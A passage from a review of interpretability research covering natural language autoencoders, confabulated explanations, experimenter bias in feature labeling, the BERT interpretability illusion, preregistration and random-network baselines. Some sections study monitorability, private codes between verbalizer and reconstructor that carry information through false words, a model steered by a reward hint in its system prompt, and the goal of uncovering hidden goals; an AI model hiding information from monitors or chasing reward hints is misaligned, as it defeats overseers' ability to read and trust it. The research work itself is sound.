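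Reinforcement learning then makes texts with smaller reconstruction errors more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned in the warm start. The reconstructor continues to train on the new texts. The final FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8. A language model therefore still influences what counts as a good explanation, but it does so at the start of training rather than by grading the texts at the end.

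### Evidence that the texts are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested whether the texts contain information that the state should hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five tests improved during training, though some gains were small, such as the rise in classification accuracy from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. The team acknowledges that a language model with access to the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing NLAs.

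The interventions are stronger evidence. When Opus 4.6 continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the text, then rebuilt a state from both the original and edited texts. They added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's real state. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

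That edit might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model in the same way, which made odd answers much more common. This effect is harder to explain by saying that the edit promoted a single word. However, the behavior was brittle, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

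NLAs have also helped researchers find things they weren't looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives good evidence that the verbalizer does more than guess the input and summarize it. The researchers ran the same text through three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, and the verbalizer gave three different answers. A summary of the input would have been the same each time. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most such models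 by verbalizing the difference between their states and the original model's.

The texts can reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA texts about its own states than when given the documents themselves.

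### Identifying a state without describing it

The main objection is that a text can identify a state without saying anything true about it, as a serial number would. If the verbalizer assigned every state a number and the reconstructor had memorized which state each number stood for, the FVE would be 1, but a reader would learn nothing about the states.

The warm start rules out bare numbers but not false sentences. Suppose a set of states differs only in which weekday the input mentions, and the verbalizer always names the following day. When the input mentions Monday, it writes "the text mentions Tuesday". A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to rebuild the Monday state from the word "Tuesday", so reconstruction would be perfect even though every text was false.

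Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a more realistic example. The first half of a text lists words that a state fires on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second half gives the actual explanation, that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the first half alone. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words shift the rebuilt state, whether or not the claim is true.

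The edits to "rabbit" and "reward" showed that the words in those texts mattered. Šekrst and Geld reply that the words steered the reconstructor to a different state, and that only the intervention on Claude showed what this state does. They are right that a false description leading to the same state would have had the same reconstruction score. The interventions are still good evidence for the use claim in those two cases, but they took extra work that the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

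Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a link between truth and reconstruction by deleting single claims about the input. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim. The experiment also didn't cover claims about the model's own reasoning, where a check would be most valuable because nobody can verify those claims by reading the input.

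The same team looked for hidden codes by rewording a text or translating it into French. This reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But paraphrasing "the text mentions Tuesday" keeps the reference to Tuesday, so this test could easily miss a consistent swap like the one in the weekday example.

### Finding the right state among 1,000

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, had already found a large gap between how well a text identifies a state and how well it describes it. For each of 1,000 states from Qwen3-8B, the verbalizer wrote a text and the reconstructor rebuilt a state from it. The rebuilt state matched its original more closely than any of the other 999 states 95.7% of the time. Chalnev cautioned that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

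The descriptions often had the right structure but the wrong details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a state, each trained to recognize one property. GPT-5 read the descriptions and answered yes-or-no questions about six properties, and the probes were more accurate on all six. The gap was small for recognizing sports news (94.2% against 91.5%) but large for recognizing a language (99.5% against 50.7%, about the same as guessing). Adding multilingual training data raised the 50.7% to 78.5%.

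The state did contain some of the information missing from the texts. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the texts never contained the right answer in 50 attempts, while a probe read the answer's first digit from the state correctly every time. So a text can identify one state among a thousand and still omit what the model has computed.

### Changing one claim

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested the objection claim by claim on an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. The test replaces one claim in a text with a false alternative and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. The original texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims.

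That 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test recovered a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. If it misses claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still very low. Paraphrasing the texts barely lowered the score, but masking their content words lowered it sharply, so the score seems to depend on the general gist. Probes suggest that many of the specific facts aren't in the state at all, and so the verbalizer must be adding them.

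Dingeto also built small artificial settings in which the true content of each state is known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes similar to the weekday swap, in which the reconstruction depended on a false word. A reconstructor that had never seen the pair's texts made little use of the false words but still relied on the true ones. This shows that standard training can produce such codes, but not how common they are in NLAs for real models.

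Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to test how well texts about 40 conversations matched the network's state. The text for the right conversation matched the state better than texts for other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model falsified a single claim in each text, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original text matched the state better than the altered one only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing. The altered texts also identified the right state among 40 about as reliably as the originals did (94.9% against 95.0%). On average, a false claim in almost the same words raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim raised it by 1.78 degrees.

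The comparison assumes that the NLA's original text was true, which is doubtful because most claims in such texts have no support in the input. If an original claim was already false, replacing it with another false one need not make the reconstruction worse, even if reconstruction is sensitive to truth. The 60.2% may therefore understate how sensitive reconstruction is to truth. All the changed claims were also about the conversation, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on claims about plans or intentions.

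### Training on false descriptions

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) varied the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start. In one run, every description ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence completely within 100 steps. The sentence was the same in every description, so it took up space without helping to identify any state.

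However, when the researchers had Claude write false descriptions that varied with the input, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with the normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of this NLA's claims plausible. For the normal NLA, that share fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

One likely reason that nearly worthless descriptions identify a state so well is that even the false ones usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the input reached an FVE of 0.67. The last word, along with a vague sense of the topic, may provide most of the information that identifies the state.

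These were small NLAs for one fairly old model. According to Zhang and Turner, Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made claims that were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about names and 24% about details, although its FVE was only 0.61. A higher FVE therefore doesn't mean more truthful texts when comparing different models.

### Invented quotations

Many of the false details look like evidence. One of Zhang and Turner's inputs was about exercise and ended in the fragment "manual exer". The normal NLA correctly identified the topic and the fragment, but it quoted a sentence about "adequate muscle output" that doesn't appear in the input. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin found that released NLAs rely heavily on such invented quotations and largely summarize their input. One model's reconstructor could also use texts written for another model, but its performance dropped by about 20% to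 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Lek, Xia and colleagues measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). A language model split each text the NLAs wrote into claims and checked them against the input. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a retrained NLA's text "quoted" it as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names.

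The same texts were still useful, because a language model given only the text picked the true continuation of the input from ten options at least 96% of the time. A text with an invented name can still convey that the passage is about somebody's real name.

When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's team had found that the rate of such claims stayed roughly constant for its Claude models. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will gradually remove the false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA texts for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens, and confirming important findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that hidden goals and suspicions of being tested, which NLAs are supposed to uncover, are often the hardest to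 confirm by other methods.

### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single best guess. Suppose a state can point north, south, east or west, each equally likely, and a text correctly says "east or west". This rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain point in opposite directions and average to zero. For states of length 1, the smallest possible expected error is

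$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert_2$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the states that fit the text. With or without the text, the result is 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of states that fit a text. The reconstructor sees a noisy copy of the state along with the text and tries to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either north or east, "east or west" now settles the question, and the verbalizer gets credit for it. Compared with their own NLAs trained in the usual way, Flow-NLA gave these results:

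| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per text | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

The texts contain fewer false or unsupported claims and are about as useful for classification, though they are slightly worse for predicting the behavior of two of the models. Most claims still lack support. The new objective rewards more kinds of information, but it doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

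### Changing the model under study

Dingeto's repair, called RECAP, trains the model that the NLA is meant to explain. Researchers choose some content in advance, such as whether certain words occurred recently, and add simple linear predictors that try to read it from the state. The model then learns to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

where the first term is its usual loss on predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets the balance. This pushes the model to store the chosen content in a form that is easy to read.

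In the artificial settings, new NLAs trained on these models described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small real language model, where about 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the input, up from 6% without RECAP. Independent probes did much better than the verbalizer. Even when an adversary replaced true words with false ones, choosing the swaps that best preserved the reconstruction score, a probe ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% without RECAP.

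The model's ordinary performance fell negligibly with 64 chosen words but noticeably with 512. RECAP also can't be added to a finished model without further training, and it doesn't help with content that nobody chose in advance. It doesn't establish the use claim either, since changing the state barely affected the model's behavior. And if the probes are the reliable part, researchers are again checking for concepts they thought of beforehand, which NLAs were supposed to make unnecessary.

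### Bringing back the judge

Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer more information, including states from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens. They also used a language model to reward claims that the input confirmed and penalize claims that the input contradicted. This made claims about the input substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers artificially added to the state.

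Their results are another reason not to rely on reconstruction alone. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less informative about the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer.

But when Bazzani and Mossing optimized for the judge's approval throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged texts. They ended up training on reconstruction alone for 500 steps and adding the judge only for the last 50.

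## How far do researchers' expectations shape the labels?

Even when a language model or a reconstruction score replaces the human judge, researchers still choose what to test and what to report, and they usually hope their components will turn out to be understandable. Experimenter bias is the unintended influence of such hopes and expectations on a study's results.

In a classic experiment published in 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain, to teach to run a maze (described in Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968, *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*). Six students heard that their rats were bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs would be poor at mazes for genetic reasons. The supposedly bright rats did better from the start, while the supposedly dull ones made poor progress and sometimes wouldn't leave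 the starting position. Students with "bright" rats also found them more pleasant and said they handled them more often and more gently. The two groups of rats differed only in what the students believed about them, though twelve students are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

Rosenthal and Jacobson point out that an expectation can change the subject's behavior or only what the observer perceives. Gentle handling may well help a rat, but a neuron's activation on a given sentence is the same whoever runs the network. In interpretability, expectations can therefore affect only what researchers choose to examine and how they interpret it.

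### Where expectations can enter

Researchers first choose which kind of component to study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers tend to assume the level where their method gave promising results is also the level that explains the behavior. A team whose autoencoder produces attractive features will look for explanations in features, and may never check whether neurons or whole groups of components explain the same behavior better. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of component as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists did this for the prefrontal cortex and found that they could still read task information from the remaining cells after excluding the individually selective ones.

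Suppose the team studies the hypothetical "days of the week" component. They might present it in their paper, or pick a tidier one from the thousands they have. If they read only its twenty strongest examples, all of them will fit the label. If they read further and find football results, they might broaden the label to "scheduled events" and count those results as support for it. They may also grade the label themselves. They will probably stop searching once a label seems right, but continue when nothing fits. Someone who expects features to make sense and neurons not to might spend an hour on a puzzling feature but only a minute on a puzzling neuron. None of this requires dishonesty, because each decision has a reasonable justification.

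Having a language model write the labels removes only some of the researchers' choices. Researchers still select the examples and write the prompt, and the model's training data may include labels that others have published.

### Finding patterns in BERT

The most direct evidence of how readily people find patterns comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The datasets were questions from the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded 768 numbers from BERT's final layer that summarize it, and treated each number as a neuron. They also tested random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of the 768 numbers.

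An annotator saw ten sentences from one dataset and decided whether they shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The ten were either the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set:

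| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns annotators found also covered more of the sentences in the top-activating sets, with an average of 6.8 out of ten for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences.

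The random sets show how often people see a pattern that has nothing to do with the network. Counting each annotator separately, they found one in 19 of 58 readings, or about a third. Some of these patterns were probably real, since a dataset may contain many sentences on the same topic. But a researcher who works alone has no second annotator to disagree. If that researcher reads five random sets, the chance of finding a pattern in at least one is

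$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{58}\right)^5 \approx 0.86$$

A paper that presented only that set would look convincing.

Most of the patterns found in the top-activating sentences were really there, but they changed with the dataset. On Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia datasets, its top sentences began with dates and described events, such as talks in June 2006 about a new stadium for Everton. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have had a plausible label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

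Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers decided by hand which descriptions meant the same thing, so this average also depends on how broadly they interpreted the descriptions.

### Why one neuron seemed to have several meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes of the illusion. One is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers BERT produces for that sentence. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly on Quora therefore come from a different region of BERT's internal space than those from Wikipedia, and needn't resemble them.

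Patterns also appear because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences form clusters. The sentences farthest along a direction, even a random one, often come from the same cluster and share a topic. The ten farthest sentences can all be about songs even if sentences farther along that direction aren't generally more likely to be about songs.

To test this, the researchers compared two histograms. One shows how similar the top-activating sentences are to their nearest neighbors in the whole dataset, and the other shows how similar they are to one another. The overlap score is the area shared by both histograms divided by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical histograms. The score should be high if the top sentences all come from one cluster. It averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the rest.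 This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but both averages are close to zero. The test supports the explanation, but it is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the patterns come primarily from such clusters.

They also checked whether a few unusual sentences were responsible for the illusion. One Quora question, about Snoop Dogg's use of the word "lolos", was a top-activating sentence for 56 neurons. The most unusual 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion remained when they left out the most unusual 10%.

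The last cause is annotator error. The number of patterns that the six annotators reported ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. They judged different numbers of sets, so some of this variation may come from the sets they happened to see. But Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that the annotators imagined some of the patterns.

BERT's neurons carry some consistent information. The researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen in a single dataset only 1.7% of the time, and almost never in all four. But the tokens with the most such trends included "can", "is" and "are", and nobody reading ten sentences would notice that "can" was slightly more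 common than usual.

### What blinding fixed and what it left open

The annotators didn't know which sets were random, so a belief that neurons have meanings can't easily explain the gap between 80% and 14%. An annotator inclined to see patterns everywhere would have seen them in the random sets too.

The blinding wasn't perfect. An annotator who knew the sentences came from Wikipedia may have expected to find history or geography. The same unusual sentences also kept appearing for different neurons, so an annotator who recognized one could guess that the set wasn't random. The annotators were apparently the researchers themselves, since the paper describes the annotation in the first person.

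A bigger limitation is that blinding couldn't prevent the illusion. The Quora questions used to label neuron 221 really were about songs, so an annotator who said so wasn't favoring a hypothesis. Only a second dataset showed that the label didn't hold elsewhere, and the random directions were needed to show that finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences doesn't make the neuron special.

### Researchers who rate their own components

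In several of the studies described earlier, the researchers were also the raters. Adam Jermyn scored features from his own team's autoencoder, Paulo and Belrose took their own intruder test, and Parkhamchuk and Payne judged labels by criteria they had written. Nobody seems to have counted how common this is in interpretability. The nearest figure comes from research on text generation, which relies on similar ratings. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers with human evaluations. Of the papers that gave some information about their annotators, 13% had used their own authors.

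There are practical reasons for this. Judging a component can take specialist knowledge, and Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, acknowledge that experts who aren't already working on the tool under evaluation are hard to find. But they also cite research showing that experts can be vastly overconfident in their understanding of explanation methods they helped design. Many of the human studies they read don't disclose how participants were connected to the researchers who ran them.

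The risk that researchers' expectations shape the labels is smaller in a task with a right answer, such as the intruder test, than with a rubric like Jermyn's. Outside raters also reduce it, because they have less reason to be generous. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described components and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100. Some components came from circuits the researchers had found, and others were random features and neurons. But the crowdworkers saw the tokens that activated each component most strongly, so their ratings were still subject to the bias in that selection.

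Blinding protects comparisons between methods better than it protects claims such as "most features are interpretable". In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether randomly sampled features were interpretable. They didn't know which features came from a standard autoencoder and which from a new design, so they couldn't favor the new one. If they were all too willing to answer "yes", the percentage of features rated interpretable would have been too high for both designs, but the comparison would still have been fair because both benefited equally.

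No published study appears to have compared blinded and unblinded labeling of the same components, so the size of the bias is unmeasured. The rat experiment would be easy to adapt. Two groups of raters could label identical components, with one group told that the components came from a promising new method and the other that they came from a failed training run. Any difference in average scores beyond chance would be due to expectation.

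### Hand-picked features

Papers usually introduce a method with a few impressive features. Bricken and colleagues defend their detailed case studies as an "existence proof" that an autoencoder can find features that have specific effects and don't correspond to any neuron. A few good examples are enough to show that, however the researchers chose them. They argued separately that the typical feature is interpretable, using the random sample that Jermyn scored. They also published the activating examples and output effects of every feature in 90 dictionaries, so readers could look at the ones the paper left out.

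This defense is sound as long as readers keep the two claims separate, but a memorable name makes that difficult. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher who had also trained sparse autoencoders argued that names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give a false sense of security, and compared this one to calling water "the drowning liquid". The critic estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. By Anthropic's own ratings, the text at the median activation was irrelevant to the bridge.

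The critic also objected to how Anthropic had displayed the examples. Anthropic drew them from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, so rare, strong activations got as much space as common, weak ones. Stating what share of the activations falls in each interval would correct the impression that they are equally common. The critic also suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the feature fires on each occurrence, which would show how many mentions it misses.

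How accurate a feature's name needs to be depends on what researchers use the feature for. For steering, they can set the activation so high that only the strongest meaning matters. But someone who used a "code error" feature to shut down an unsafe system would get false alarms whenever the feature fired on something else. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss some real errors.

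One commenter replied that strong activations deserve more weight because removing weak ones has less effect on the model's predictions. If a feature fires on the bridge 10 times at strength 10 and on other things 90 times at strength 1, the label fits 10% of the activations but 53% of the total activation strength (100 of 190). The second figure seems a fairer summary of what the feature contributes, though the commenter agreed that weak activations still matter.

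The critic also compared lists of features. Anthropic had listed 22 additional safety-related features from a dictionary of about a million, and the critic found related features from the 34-million dictionary for only seven of them. Another commenter objected that Anthropic's lists weren't exhaustive, and was 80% confident that the larger dictionary contained counterparts for at least some of the 22. If so, the low count may partly reflect which features Anthropic chose to list, and readers of the report couldn't tell whether it did.

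*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) suggests that this is a general problem. Counterfactual explanations describe how an input would have to change for a model to make a different decision. The study found that cherry-picked explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even when outsiders know a lot about the process that produced them. Repeating the stated procedure doesn't help much, because it doesn't show which alternatives the researchers left out. The study concludes that constraints have to be in place before anyone produces the explanations.

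### Remedies and how often researchers use them

Random sampling is the simplest constraint, because it stops researchers from cherry-picking components. The available count again comes from text generation, where 60.7% of the papers surveyed in *Better than Random* (2024) had sampled at random for their human evaluations and the rest didn't say how they had sampled. According to the same study, different random samples can produce different rankings of the same systems. A small random sample can still be misleading by chance.

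A rubric written in advance stops raters from adjusting the standard to suit each case. The two computer science students who graded component descriptions for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* used written definitions and an example for every score. They worked independently, and the interface hid which model had written each description. Mei and colleagues found that only around half of the papers they read included guidelines for annotators, 46% reported how well the annotators agreed, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring quality. Mei and colleagues counted papers that gave any information at all, so these figures overstate how many reported these details fully.

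Raters can follow the same rubric and still see different concepts in the same images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks for this. Four people and two AI models looked at images generated to illustrate 100 random features, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept and described that concept in their own words. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. If everyone gives a feature a 4 but one rater writes "wheels" and another writes "shadows", the high score doesn't mean that they understood the feature the same way.

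Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on a different dataset, which is the only one of these remedies that would have exposed the problem with neuron 221. Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers do this.

Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) clearly reported testing explanations on people. But they read only the 253 papers that used terms like "user test" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract, so they missed any study that described its participants differently there. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had tested with users. The true share is therefore probably well above 0.7%, though still low for a field that aims to explain AI to people.

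Preregistration goes further than a rubric. Researchers publicly record their hypothesis, method and criteria for success before running the experiment, so that readers can distinguish a prediction from an explanation thought of afterward. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals don't require it. In other fields, researchers who have tried it say it can add stress and lengthen projects, but on the whole they recommend it.

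*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the ease of repeating experiments is a reason to preregister them, though some object that it makes preregistration pointless. Without preregistration, researchers can keep trying configurations until one works, and readers will never know about the others. Researchers can do the same with autoencoders, prompts for writing labels, and firing thresholds. A dishonest researcher could still lie in a preregistration, but a public record makes the lie riskier.

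*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes an interpretability project that set numerical pass marks before the analysis. A claim that missed its mark counted as failed, so the researchers couldn't quietly replace it with a weaker one. Three of the project's most useful results came from such failures. Researchers can still set pass marks too low, but readers can see what the marks were.

Interpretability papers seem to rarely include tests that could show their claims to be false. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found none with what they considered a proper test of this kind for its causal claims, though three had a partial check. They picked the papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the result is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Their standard was also strict. They found no such test even in a 2023 study that Huang and colleagues designed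 to find out whether OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons were wrong. That study is apparently the audit described earlier.

Preregistration allows exploratory findings as long as researchers identify them as exploratory. The strongest objection to using it in interpretability is that it could discourage unexpected discoveries, since researchers often don't know what a component does until they have looked at it and so can't write the label in advance. To allow for this, a team could explore half of its features freely, then record its labeling procedure, rubric and pass mark before looking at the other half.

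## Do untrained networks pass the same tests?

Annotators found as many patterns in random directions as in BERT's neurons, which made the neuron patterns less impressive. Researchers call a comparison case like this, where there is nothing learned to find, a null model. If a trained network and a null model get the same score on a test, the score is not evidence that anyone has found something the network learned.

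For a whole network, the usual null model has the same architecture but random weights. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues used one to check saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomized the weights. A map that traces the outline of a bird may look right just because the outline is in the picture.

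### Trained and randomized language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model:

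| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | The model's random weights before training | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
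| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token appears |

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 random features and graded the labels, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The results were similar in many other settings, including with some autoencoders trained on ten times as much text.

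The scores also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a very small one, with twice as many features as the layer's activations have dimensions and four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than their standard autoencoders did, but its labels scored about as well.

Smaller randomized networks did worse. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues report that their randomized models also scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, and that the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as size increased. But they also describe the two scores for the 70-million-weight model as similar, so the gap there may not have been large. They suggest that the larger autoencoders they trained for larger models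 have more specific features, which would make the grader's task easier.

### Features that fire on one word

In the step-0 version of the largest model, one feature fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In a randomized version, another feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Both features respond to a token's spelling regardless of its meaning.

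The labels make the random network's features sound more sophisticated than they are. Llama labeled the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only this label might think the random network had a concept of authority.

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argued that features that fire on a single token explain most of the similarity in scores. Such a feature is the easiest kind to label, because the grader only has to look for that token. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found that many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the other features.

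Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depends on particular tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

$H$ is 0 if all the activation falls on "trainers", and $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, if it is spread evenly over eight tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

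High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy in every layer. Entropy and label score are more informative together. In the randomized models, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse labels. The trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. An average label score over 100 features hides this difference.

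Trained networks also have single-token features. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzed 3.5 million features from five models and found that the single-token ones were concentrated in the first layer. A good average score in that layer is therefore especially weak evidence of anything beyond token recognition.

### Are the scores broken?

One reading of these results is that the scores are broken, because they give good marks to networks that have learned nothing. Another is that they correctly report simple structure that a random network passes on from its input. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, and $z$ is a list with only a few nonzero entries, then $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

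$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same and sparse, so an autoencoder could still recover it. This formula leaves out the functions, like ReLU, that real networks apply between multiplications.

Heap and colleagues therefore tested small random networks with a ReLU layer and found that they could make their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs were random noise. So some of the apparent structure may come from the architecture rather than the text. They did not determine which explanation matters more for Pythia.

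The noise control suggests that the scores detect something real, because the labels stopped working once a token no longer had a consistent embedding. The label "the word 'trainers'" would predict when the feature in the untrained network fires, so the prediction claim would be true. But a good score doesn't show that the network learned the concept. The use claim makes little sense for these networks, because their next-token predictions are very poor with or without the autoencoder.

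Heap and colleagues similarly conclude only that a high average label score doesn't show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained networks. They don't say that autoencoders find nothing extra.

### Chess positions

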